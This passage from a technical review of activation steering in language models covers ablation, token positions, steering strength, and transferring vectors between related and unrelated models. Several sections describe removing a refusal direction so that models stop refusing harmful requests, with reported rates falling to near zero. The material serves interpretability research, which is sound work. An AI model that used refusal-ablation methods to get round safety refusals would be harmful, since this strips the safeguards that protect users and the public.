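Switching off the harmful-request features does almost nothing at layer 9 but has a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31 it also raises compliance on self-reference questions by 0.65, compared with 0.05 at layer 20, and changes the replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings like "This is a dangerous request". Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 has more to do with producing the language of refusal than with the type of request.

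An ablation at all layers would combine these effects into one result. If it stopped both kinds of refusal, a researcher might conclude that the two kinds share a direction throughout the network, even though they might share one only near the end.

These numbers are rough, however, because each comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. The 95% interval for the increase of 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35, and the self-reference effect at layer 20 is compatible with zero. The classifiers are also uncertain, because 10 examples of each kind are too few to determine a direction in a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are specific to a layer, so the experiment is closer to a matched sweep than to removing one direction at three depths. It shows that the same kind of ablation has different effects at different layers, so "all layers" shouldn't be treated as a single place.

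### Whether zero is the right value

Ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, which assumes that zero means the property is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that this assumption is unjustified. They treat the amount of refusal in an activation as an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and say the constant is needed because ordinary activations often lie far from zero. Dang and Ngo (2026) report in *Centered Ablation* the same geometry after the last layer, where activations cluster around a shared direction far from the origin.

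The toy vectors from the beginning illustrate the objection. The texts with the property have the mean (6, 4), those without it have the mean (2, 1), and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The two means have components of 7.2 and 2.2 along this direction. Ablation sets both to 0, which moves the first group 2.2 further than necessary and also moves the second group, which should have stayed put.

The correction is to set the component to its average on examples without the property. If m₋ is the mean activation on those examples, the operation becomes

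x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀm₋

In the toy case, the last term adds 2.2 times the direction, or (1.76, 1.32), so the activation (5, 10) becomes (−1.24, 5.32) instead of the (−3, 4) that plain ablation gave. Marshall and colleagues then add αv, where v is the full difference-in-means vector. Whatever the prompt, the component along the direction then matches that of the average harmless prompt when α = 0 and the average harmful prompt when α = 1.

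They tested the corrected version on ten models, at a single layer near the middle of each. It controlled refusal more consistently than adding the vector, which leaves the result dependent on the prompt. The most striking failure of plain ablation was in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a state forward. With plain ablation it produced strings of digits and word fragments, while with the corrected version it produced coherent text. This is good evidence that zero can be a bad value, but a result from a recurrent network is little evidence of how often the problem occurs in transformers.

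The correction wasn't perfect either. In Llama 3 8B, control was best at α values of about −0.5 and 1.5, beyond the two averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that the ablation may not erase all the information. Since they edit only one layer, later layers may also rebuild part of what the edit removed.

Arditi and colleagues' selection rule rejects any direction whose ablation noticeably changes the predictions on harmless instructions, so it probably tends to reject directions along which the harmless average is far from zero. This would explain why plain ablation had such small side effects in their 13 models, even if the affine objection is right in general.

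The objection matters more when the direction is applied at layers other than its source. The average harmless activation changes with depth, and if activations double in length between layers 12 and 28, the average's component along the direction may double too. A researcher who applies the correction at every layer therefore needs a separate value of r̂ᵀm₋, which represents "no refusal", for each layer, even if the direction stays the same.

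## Using a vector at token positions other than its source

Arditi and colleagues compute a refusal direction at one token position, then remove it at every position and every layer. Nearly every steering method also applies its vector at new positions, though papers usually don't comment on this. The table shows where five methods compute a vector and where they apply it.

| Method | Computed at | Applied at |
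|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | each token of a short pair of prompts | the same number of tokens, normally at the front of the user's prompt |
| Panickssery and colleagues | the answer letter | every token after the prompt |
| Arditi and colleagues | one token between the instruction and the reply | every token |
| *Line of Sight* | the average over all image tokens | every image token |
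| *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* | the average over all answer tokens | every answer token, during training |

Turner and colleagues come closest to keeping vectors at their source positions. They pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens and subtract token by token, so a pair of five-token prompts gives five vectors, which they add to five consecutive tokens. The vectors stay in order, but one computed at "Love" may be added to "I" or "The". Panickssery and colleagues use vectors further from their source, because a vector computed at an answer letter is added to tokens that aren't answer letters when the model writes an ordinary answer. An average over answer tokens has no single source position, and during generation the natural equivalent of the last row is to add the average to each new token.

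Computing a vector at a fixed position only makes sense if that position has the same role in every prompt. The tenth token doesn't, because prompts differ in length. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) therefore takes activations from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It uses markers both before and after the user's text. The ones before it are useful only because attention in these models runs in both directions. In an ordinary transformer, a marker before the user's text can't receive information from it, so the mean activations for the two sets of prompts would be identical there and the vector would be zero.

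For a property like refusal, which the model has to determine before it replies, the vector can be taken from the marker tokens after the prompt. A property spread over the whole text, such as its language, may need an average over tokens. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from the mean over all tokens than from the last token, which is often punctuation and carries little information about the language.

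### How one steered token affects the rest

At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token from the residual stream. Each token's attention output is an average of the values of that token and all earlier ones, with weights that depend on their keys. The model stores the keys and values, so if a token is steered once, the altered versions remain in use for the rest of the text.

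Suppose steering shifts a token's value by d and leaves the weights alone. If S is the set of steered tokens and wⱼ is the weight on token j, the output of attention at a later token shifts by

d · Σ wⱼ, summed over the tokens j in S

If steering shifts a token's value vector by d and an attention head gives that token 10% of its weight, the head's output shifts by 0.1d. Steering every token in the same way shifts the output by d, because the weights add up to 1. Steering all 200 tokens in a prompt therefore has only ten times the effect of steering that one token. Attention averages the shifts, which is one reason to expect diminishing returns from steering more tokens.

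Steering every token also changes the current token's activations directly, and its skip connections carry that change to later layers. An injection earlier in the text affects the current token only through attention or through the words it has changed. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of repeated steering compound over layers and generated tokens until they damage the text. It instead changes the stored keys and values of one token, once, after the model has processed the prompt.

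If we add the vector only at layer 12, its copies don't accumulate there, because the input to that layer comes from earlier layers, which the injection doesn't act on. The response of later layers can still build up, and so can the influence of words the model wouldn't otherwise have written.

A vector added at a single token also has to be added early enough in the network, because later tokens can attend to the change only in the layers above it. No layers remain after the last one, so a vector added there can directly change only the next word. Any effect on later text comes through that word, as with the opening words in the experiments on last-layer vectors.

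### One position against many

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) made the oldest comparison, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, write a particular sentence. They added the vector either at every token or only at the first, and scored the output by its overlap with the target sentence, where 100 is a perfect match.

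| Where the vector goes in | Every token | First token only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |

Adding a vector at a middle layer, at the first token only, can determine a sentence of up to 128 tokens almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the effect of a single injection can persist. But Subramani and colleagues optimised each vector for the positions where they then used it, so this table doesn't show the effect of moving a vector to other positions, such as using a first-token vector at every token.

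Turner and colleagues apply their vectors at token positions other than the source. They made one vector by subtracting the activations for an empty prompt from those for the word "weddings". At the best layer, it led more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions to mention weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The test is lenient, since one wedding-related word is enough, but they steer only a few tokens.

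The most direct comparison for difference-in-means vectors is *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), which varies the duration and strength of steering while keeping the layer and direction the same. Steering starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of tokens. Zhu and Zhu measured safe replies to harmful requests and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, in OLMo 3 7B. For each duration, they chose the strength that maximized safety while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy.

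Steering briefly kept most of the safety gained by steering the whole reply and preserved more accuracy. Longer steering gave a little more safety but reduced accuracy more. In a comparison of steering one token, five tokens and the whole reply at different strengths, the short versions again offered the better trade-off, and increasing the strength of full steering mostly just reduced accuracy. The pattern was broadly the same in four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and on five tasks, although full steering sometimes achieved stronger control.

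I would not read too much into the exact ranking of durations.

The available strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so they may include a value close to the best strength for one duration but not for another.

Two of the tasks concern how the model formats the final answer to a mathematics problem, which comes only after its reasoning. Brief steering at the start still worked on these tasks, so its effect isn't limited to opening a reply with "Sorry". Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments can't show whether the altered activations or the generated words carry the effect forward. One way to test this would be to paste the first steered words into an unsteered reply and let the model continue. If the behaviour is just as strong, the words are enough to carry the effect.

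Steering extra token positions can improve results. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct towards transcribing speech, and steering both the text and audio tokens gave 43.9% better transcription on one dataset and 19.1% on another than steering the text tokens alone. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), steering five positions spread over the prompt gave 71.1% accuracy on a test of choosing the more plausible explanation, against 65.5% for the last token alone. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra positions. In a separate run, two positions kept 71% of the gain and three kept 94%. The steering in that paper comes from trained probes, not one fixed vector, so it may make better use of extra positions.

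The difference may arise because these two tasks depend on how the model processes its input, while refusal and formatting depend on how it writes the reply. Adding a vector at the last prompt token cannot change what the model has already computed at earlier tokens. The best position can also vary within a single task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* found that steering at the worked examples in the prompt was best on average for mathematics problems, but not in every language.

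### When a position stops mattering

The image experiment in *Line of Sight* shows how position and layer interact. It used difference-in-means vectors from 50 random pairs of image classes, adding each vector at every image token of a new picture. Steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, so the steering preserved the rest of the scene.

This steering worked best at early layers. Setting the image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the description. Coherence is a weak measure, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would score well too, but the steering vectors also lost their influence on the content at later layers. The information from the image had probably moved to later tokens by then.

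A vector can be right for a position and still do nothing, because later tokens no longer attend to that position in a way that affects the output. The same may happen at ordinary prompt tokens in a text model. If so, a transfer sweep over layers that steers only those tokens could show a drop in the vector's effect that wouldn't appear if the sweep steered all tokens.

The researchers also tried to steer the image tokens with two kinds of vector derived from text, but neither did better than random vectors. One kind used the output matrix's entries for the class names, and the other used activations from the same layer, computed at text tokens. The layer and weights were the same in the second case, so sharing coordinates isn't enough for a vector to transfer between positions if the model represents a concept differently at different kinds of token. Text and image representations became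 more alike in deeper layers, but steering the image tokens there has little effect.

### Reasoning traces

The usual ways of matching positions don't work for the long chains of reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Token 200 may be part of a calculation in one trace and the start of a correction in another. Activations at the template markers can't reflect what happens in the reasoning, because the markers come before it.

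Averaging over the whole trace avoids the problem but dilutes the effect of any brief behavior. If a model spends 20 of 1,000 tokens correcting itself, and the activations differ only there, the difference averaged over the whole trace has 2% of the norm of the difference averaged over those 20 tokens.

Recent work instead matches positions by what the model is doing. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) generated traces for 500 tasks with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o label the passages by behaviour. It computes each vector from the labelled passage and the token just before it, using up to 10 tokens. The preceding token matters because the model produces the first word of the new behaviour there. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, where a model abandons one approach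 for another. It also uses labels from GPT-4o, and can take activations at a fixed distance before the ends of sentences.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies the complete activation from one token of a reasoning trace, without averaging, into the last token of a prompt that asks for a direct answer to the same question. Traces don't need to be aligned, but the copy replaces the receiving token's entire activation. The method therefore tests whether that one activation is useful there, not whether a general direction is.

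Labels show where to compute a vector in a finished trace, but during generation nobody knows in advance where the model will backtrack. The researcher has to either steer every token or detect when the model is about to do so.

### Trading position against strength

A weaker push at many tokens can resemble a stronger push at one. Zhu and Zhu work out the exchange rate for a single attention head. If λ is the coefficient at every token in a set S, the matching coefficient at one token j of that set is

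β = λ · (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If the set has 80% of the weight and token j has 8%, then β is 10λ. A test in OLMo 3 7B compared 128 tokens steered at λ = 0.1 with one token steered at various strengths. The predicted strength reproduced the attention output better than the others tested.

Following the formula won't necessarily produce the intended behaviour. Each head has its own attention weights, which change as the reply gets longer, so no single β works for all of them. The vector can also change the steered token's key, and therefore the weight that the formula treats as fixed. Even a perfect match to full steering might reproduce the damage that full steering causes.

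The formula also leaves out normalisation, which limits how far extra strength can make up for missing positions. Suppose the vector is perpendicular to the activation and has a relative strength of 10%. After normalisation, the component along the vector is about 0.1 of the activation's length. Making that component ten times as large takes a relative strength of 1,000%, a hundred times the original, which leaves almost none of the token's other content.

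Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, measured the trade-off by steering each token with probability p, using directions from sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction at the same coefficient, while steering towards fear or sadness kept over 75% of the effect at p = 0.7. When they tuned the coefficient for each p, the best value rose as p fell. In Gemma 2 2B, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as they steered more tokens.

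The 95% figure may slightly overstate how well partial steering works. In one of the paper's examples, steering half the tokens lowers toxicity from 0.17 to about 0.0001, the same level as steering all of them, so full steering has no room to do better.

They also compared steering random tokens with steering a block at the start. Random tokens did better, with about twice the effect on fear at p = 0.5. But a single coin flip determines whether the block is steered, so half the texts receive no steering. Even if steering the block worked just as well on the texts that received it, its average effect would be half as large. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the task once the amount of steering is equal.

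To separate the effect of position from that of strength, a researcher should therefore tune the strength for each set of positions and compare the results under the same limit on side effects. The 80% accuracy floor that Zhu and Zhu use is a rough version of such a limit. The researcher should measure side effects over a whole generated reply, because a measure based on one predicted token misses most of what repeated steering does later.

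Equal budgets alone don't show whether a particular position matters, so the researcher can also steer the same number of randomly chosen tokens for comparison. The position matters if steering the last prompt token works better than steering a random one at its best strength. If steering five chosen tokens works no better than steering five random ones, only the number of tokens matters.

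## Copying a vector between models that share a base

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but not its shape. Llama 2 7B and its chat version have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width, so a researcher can take a vector from layer 13 of one model and add it unchanged at layer 13 of the other. The vector's coordinates should also keep their meaning, because the chat model started from the base model's weights and fine-tuning usually moves them only a little.

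A small change in the weights preserves the effect of most vectors, but not necessarily all. Suppose part of a layer takes the dot product of a two-number stream with the weights (1, 0.1), and fine-tuning changes these weights to (1, 0.3). The response to the vector (1, 0) stays at 1, while the response to (0, 1) triples from 0.1 to 0.3. Training for a behaviour changes the weights that matter for it, so the effect of a steering vector for that behaviour may well change too.

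### From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors for their behaviours in the 7B base model, compared them layer by layer with the chat model's own vectors, and added them to the chat model. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors declined with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. The copied vectors had a substantial effect, strongest between layers 10 and 15. Panickssery and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Meta used to make the chat model, changed the representations less between layers 7 and 15.

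The angles between the base and chat vectors roughly agree with the steering effects, but the chat model's own vectors also work best around layer 13. A base vector would probably work best there even if it matched the chat model's vector equally well at every layer. Dividing the base vector's effect at each layer by the effect of the chat model's own vector would test for this.

The high cosines at the first layers don't mean much, because vectors from those layers contain little of the behaviour. The chat model received its questions inside instruction tags, so if the base model's prompts had no tags, some of the difference in angle comes from the format rather than the training.

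### Truthfulness and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a version that other developers made by training the base on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

For truthfulness, the prompt contained four labelled statements and a fifth that the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The vector is the difference in means between true and false statements at the last token. Du and colleagues measured its effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) divided by the largest possible change. If adding the vector moves this difference from −0.6 to 0.68, the effect is 1.28/1.6 = 0.8.

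On six datasets, the Instruct model's own vectors had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's vectors had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. The base vector was slightly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the two fine-tuned models, and the cosines were also high. The transfer clearly worked, but the test may have been easy because the answer is always one of the same two words. The vector may work partly by raising the score of "TRUE", and fine-tuning probably wouldn't change how the model does that.

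The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues used the method of Arditi and colleagues, removing the refusal direction at all layers for harmful requests and adding it at one layer for harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that open with a refusal phrase.

| Test | Receiving model | No steering | Own vector | SFT model's vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
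| Removal, harmful requests | SFT | 99 | 79 | same as own | 99 |
| Removal, harmful requests | Instruct | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Addition, harmless requests | SFT | 1 | 100 | same as own | 85 |
| Addition, harmless requests | Instruct | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction, so the base model's vector has limited use afterwards. That vector does have very low cosine similarity to the other two. But Du and colleagues select the best layer and token position separately for each model, so some of the difference in direction may come from comparing different layers or positions.

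The problem may instead be the base model's vector itself. The SFT and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base model, so if fine-tuning had changed the coordinates, a vector from one should fail in the other. Yet adding the SFT model's vector makes the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own vector lowers this only to 17%. The difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly represent the topic rather than refusal.

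Transfer from chat to base models fits this explanation. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) reports that a refusal vector from the chat model can both induce and bypass refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Du and colleagues tested transfer from base to chat in the same two model families and again found it poor. It seems best to compute a refusal vector in the model that refuses clearly.

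The base vector's 85% refusal rate in the SFT model is harder to explain, because it has very low cosine similarity with that model's own vector. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether the SFT model refuses in response to any disturbance of that size.

### Vectors trained for mathematics

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* covers the largest set of direct copies. For this experiment, Sinii and colleagues gave each model a full set of vectors, one per layer, and trained the whole set together by reinforcement learning. They then put one model's set into a related model and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. The score is

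(accuracy with the copied vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with the model's own vectors − accuracy with none)

A score of 1 means the copied vectors work as well as the receiving model's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative score means they do harm. "Math" is a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

| Vectors copied | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
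| From base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | no Math model |
| From Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no Math model |
| From Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | no Math model |
| From Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no Math model |

Most copied vectors help, which Sinii and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the useful directions. Scores are higher for transfer from base to Instruct (0.94, 0.55 and 0.74) than from Instruct to base (0.38, 0.36 and 0.28).

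Some of this asymmetry comes from the score, which divides by the receiving model's gain from its own vectors, and the asymmetry looks quite different in percentage points. The 7B Instruct model gains only 3.1 points from its own vectors (35.8% to 38.9%), while the 7B base model gains 24.4 (12.0% to 36.4%).

| Family | Base to Instruct, score | Base to Instruct, points gained | Instruct to base, score | Instruct to base, points gained |
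|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 9.8 | 0.38 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 13.7 | 0.28 | 2.3 |

The two directions are nearly even in the 1.5B models, and the asymmetry reverses in the 7B models. Measuring in points favors models that start with low accuracy, since they have more room to improve. A claim that base vectors transfer better shouldn't depend on the choice of measure, but for Qwen2.5 7B it does. The 7B base model's unsteered accuracy is also uncertain, with a reported spread of 5.9 points. Shifting it by that much in either direction would move the Instruct-to-base score from 0.36 to as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.48.

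In the harmful case, −0.34, accuracy fell by about one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%. Most of the drop comes from two small sets of competition problems, where accuracy fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points. It rose slightly on two of the larger sets. The same Math vectors raise the 7B base model's accuracy from 12.0% to 30.0%, so they are not generally faulty. The Instruct model probably already does most of what they induce.

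### What else could make the transfer lopsided

The asymmetry may also arise because the base model's vectors had to correct more than the Instruct model's did. The 1.5B base model scores 0.5% without vectors and 22.7% with its own. Such small additions are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. More likely, they made it work through the problem and give its answer in a form that the checking program accepts. The Instruct model already does this more often, so its vectors have less to change. If the base vectors produce both usable answers and better reasoning, copying them would give the Instruct model the improvement it lacks, while copying the Instruct vectors would give the base model only part of what it lacks. Nobody has tested this, but a first test could count how many answers the checking program can read with and without the copied vectors.

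Another possibility is that fine-tuning keeps the old representations working and adds new ones. Du and colleagues found a pattern that fits this when they copied complete activations instead of steering vectors. They replaced one model's activations on a false statement with the other model's activations on a matching true one. Copying from the base model to a fine-tuned one almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE", while copying in the opposite direction often failed. The base model would be unable to use a representation that only fine-tuning created. But this can't be a general rule for steering vectors, because refusal vectors transfer better from the chat model to the base model than the other way round.

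The Llama scores depend on the prompt format. For the results above, Sinii and colleagues gave the Instruct model the base model's chat template instead of its own. They then repeated the test with each model using its own template. The Instruct model's score went from 11.8% to 11.7% with the base vectors, and the base model's score went from 0.91% to 0.95% with the Instruct vectors. The transfer disappeared in both directions, although the models were the same. Without steering, the Instruct model had scored only 3.3% with the base model's template, so the copied vectors in the first test may mainly have helped it cope with an unfamiliar template.

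Less random token choice could again explain some of the gains. Base vectors raise the 7B Math model to 23.4%, but the model scores slightly higher without vectors if it always picks the most probable token.

### A direction that the base model doesn't act on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, by Ward, Lin and colleagues, shows that a model can represent something without acting on it. The paper studies backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the Llama model fine-tuned to reason at length.

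Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 problems, then ran both models on the same text. At layer 10 of each model, they computed the mean activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the mean over all sentences. The two resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. They then added each vector to each model and counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

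Both vectors reliably increased backtracking in the reasoning model, by similar amounts, but neither did so in the base model. Since the base model's own vector didn't work there either, this is not a failed transfer. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the model responds to the direction, as in the toy example where the weight on the second number rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

Later layers must turn the base vector into backtracking, because the vector doesn't directly raise the score of "wait". When Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix, they found no notable preference for such words. The vector also had a larger effect than several controls, including random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, although noise alone also made "Wait" noticeably more common.

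The result covers only one reasoning model, and counting words is a rough measure. The researchers judged about 83% of the sentences it flagged to be real backtracking. The direction is also present in much of the reasoning model's ordinary text, where it doesn't reliably predict backtracking. It is probably one of several signals the model uses. Still, testing both vectors in both models is much better than a one-way copy, because it can distinguish a change in the direction from a change in how the model responds to it.

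### Copying without a shared base

If copying works because the models share a base, it should fail between unrelated models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes one such test, which copies a vector from LLaDA-8B-Instruct to Llama 3 8B Instruct. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of producing one token after another. Both models have residual streams 4,096 numbers wide, so a vector from one can be added to the activations of the other.

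Removing the vector from LLaDA, the model it came from, at every layer, token and round cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%. Removing the vector computed from English prompts also cut refusals of Chinese ones from 97% to 1%. Removing the same vector from Llama 3 did not measurably change its refusals or the safety of its replies. Llama 3 can respond to this kind of intervention, since Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated its refusals by removing a vector computed from Llama 3 itself.

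Unrelated coordinates in the two models would be enough to explain this result, though the paper may be right to conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. Two random directions in a stream 4,096 wide typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. If LLaDA's direction is effectively random in Llama's coordinates, removing it leaves 99.99% of the length of Llama's own refusal direction. A copy between two ordinary transformers with different random starts should fail in the same way. To find out whether diffusion matters, a researcher would have to translate the direction into Llama's coordinates with a learned map before removing it.

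## Mapping a vector into a model with different coordinates

When direct copying fails because two models have different coordinates or widths, researchers can learn a map from one model's residual stream to the other's. They fit the map on ordinary text unrelated to the behaviour being steered, then apply the map to the steering vector.

### Fitting the map and moving the vector

Call the source model A and the receiving model B. The researcher runs both on the same texts and records the residual stream at one layer of each, which gives a pair of activations (h_A, h_B) for every text. The next step is to find the matrix M and the offset b that make

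h_B ≈ M h_A + b

as accurate as possible over all the pairs. This is an affine map, and the carried vector is Mv. The researcher rescales it to suit B and adds it at B's layer.

Sadeghi and Becker did this for all six ordered pairs of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using activations at the last token of each text. They fitted M by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

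The second term keeps the entries of M small, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty is needed because a map between Llama and Gemma has nearly 16 million entries but was fitted to only 12,800 texts (6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half). λ was chosen using 3,200 other texts.

The length of Mv doesn't mean much. The penalty shrinks the map's output, especially where A's activations predict B's poorly, and the two models' activations may have very different lengths. So Sadeghi and Becker scale Mv to length 1, add it at a fixed fraction of the length of B's activation, and measure its effect at B's own side-effect budget.

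Rescaling can hide a failed mapping. If the map loses nearly all of v, Mv is mostly estimation error, and rescaling amplifies that error to full steering strength. It would be sensible to compare the length of Mv with the lengths of other mapped difference vectors before rescaling.

### What happens to the offset

The offset b plays no part in carrying a steering vector, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations. If m₊ and m₋ are the two means in model A, their images in B differ by

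(M m₊ + b) − (M m₋ + b) = M(m₊ − m₋) = Mv

As a toy example, suppose B's activations are A's with the first number doubled, the second halved, and b = (0, 10) then added. The activations (3, 2) and (2, 1) become (6, 11) and (4, 10.5). Their difference is (1, 1) in A and (2, 0.5) in B, where b cancels in the subtraction.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted the same kind of map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, using ten million tokens of general text. Their formula for the carried vector is Mv + b, which looks like a mistake because it adds the same constant, b, to every vector, whatever the behaviour. In the toy example, it turns (1, 1) into (2, 10.5) and the opposite vector, (−1, −1), into (−2, 9.5). These results have a cosine of 0.92, so vectors for opposite behaviours would push B in almost the same direction.

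This matters more the longer b is relative to Mv. Bello and colleagues found that a refusal vector mapped from another model had about the same effect as the receiving model's own, which would be surprising if b were much longer than Mv. b may have been short, or their code may leave it out.

Their other results are harder to interpret. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, they compared the 9B model's question-by-question scores under the carried vector with those under its own vector, and found average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98. But both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate strongly even if neither vector had any effect. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation is exactly 1. The size of each vector's effect would be more informative.

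They also report direct evidence that the two models' features are linearly related, but I don't think it shows this. They took 16,384 feature vectors from a sparse autoencoder for each model and predicted the 2B model's set from the 9B model's with a linear map. The remaining error had a total size of about 114, which they consider small. If the feature vectors have length 1, as is usual, the whole 2B set has a total size of √16,384 = 128, and a linear fit with 3,584 inputs per feature would leave an error of about 113 even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, but possibly only because those matrices had larger entries.

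### Why a probe travels by the reverse map

A probe is a direction w that detects a property by turning an activation into a score, wᵀh_A, which should be high when the property is present. Using A's probe in B takes a different calculation from steering, because the researcher starts with an activation from B and needs the score A's probe would give it.

That requires a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, which the researcher fits separately with the two models exchanged. Substituting it into the score gives

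wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc

So the probe to use in B is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The constant wᵀc shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change how the texts rank.

In the toy example, the steering vector (1, 1) became (2, 0.5). The probe (1, 1) adds A's two numbers together. B doubles the first number and halves the second, so getting the same sum from B requires halving the first and doubling the second, which makes the probe (0.5, 2). The steering vector and the probe are identical in A but 62 degrees apart in B. If the map were a pure rotation, the two rules would give the same answer, since the transpose of a rotation's inverse is the rotation itself.

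Sadeghi and Becker tested what happens when probes and steering vectors are each mapped by the other's rule. Probes carried into Gemma by the transpose of the reverse map kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, while those carried by the forward map kept between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors from Gemma had 62% to 81% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector when carried by the forward map, and −13% to 7% when carried by the transpose of the reverse map. Using the wrong rule mattered much less between Llama and Qwen. That would make sense if Gemma's coordinates are stretched very unevenly compared with the other two models'.

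In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use the same two rules and also drop the offset. They found that a probe trained on Pythia 70M, a very small model, and transferred to Pythia 160M classified texts about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself.

### Other ways to get a map

**Rotation only.** The Procrustes method restricts the map to a rotation or reflection, so it preserves all lengths and angles. It computes the matrix

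C = Σ (h_B − mean of h_B)(h_A − mean of h_A)ᵀ

and factors it as C = USVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions of length 1 and S contains only scaling factors. The best rotation is UVᵀ. When the widths differ, it fits the narrower stream into the wider one without stretching it.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted rotations on the same texts as their ridge maps. The rotations transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases, and worse in the two that transferred sentiment probes into Gemma (57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91%). They didn't steer with the rotations, so these results are little evidence of whether a rotation is good enough for steering vectors.

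**Model stitching.** Chen and colleagues train the forward and reverse maps together. Their training objective penalises each map's error and the difference between an activation and its reconstruction after passing through both maps. They use 180,000 samples of web text, far more data than the ridge maps had.

The name comes from a way of checking the maps, which is to start the computation in one model and finish it in the other. Chen and colleagues joined layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. The combined model had a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. Joining them in the other direction, from 9B to 2B, gave 2.73. The small-to-large map therefore introduces substantial error, even between models of the same family. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and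 the 9B model's has 3,584, and the output of a linear map can't span more dimensions than its input has.

They then used the maps to transfer vectors that change the language of a reply. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on text in a given language and on its English translation, computed from 100 pairs of passages. In the receiving model, they set each activation's component along the transferred vector to that component's average on text in the language. They tested this on 163 English prompts that don't ask for another language. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended language for some of the 20 languages.

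| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
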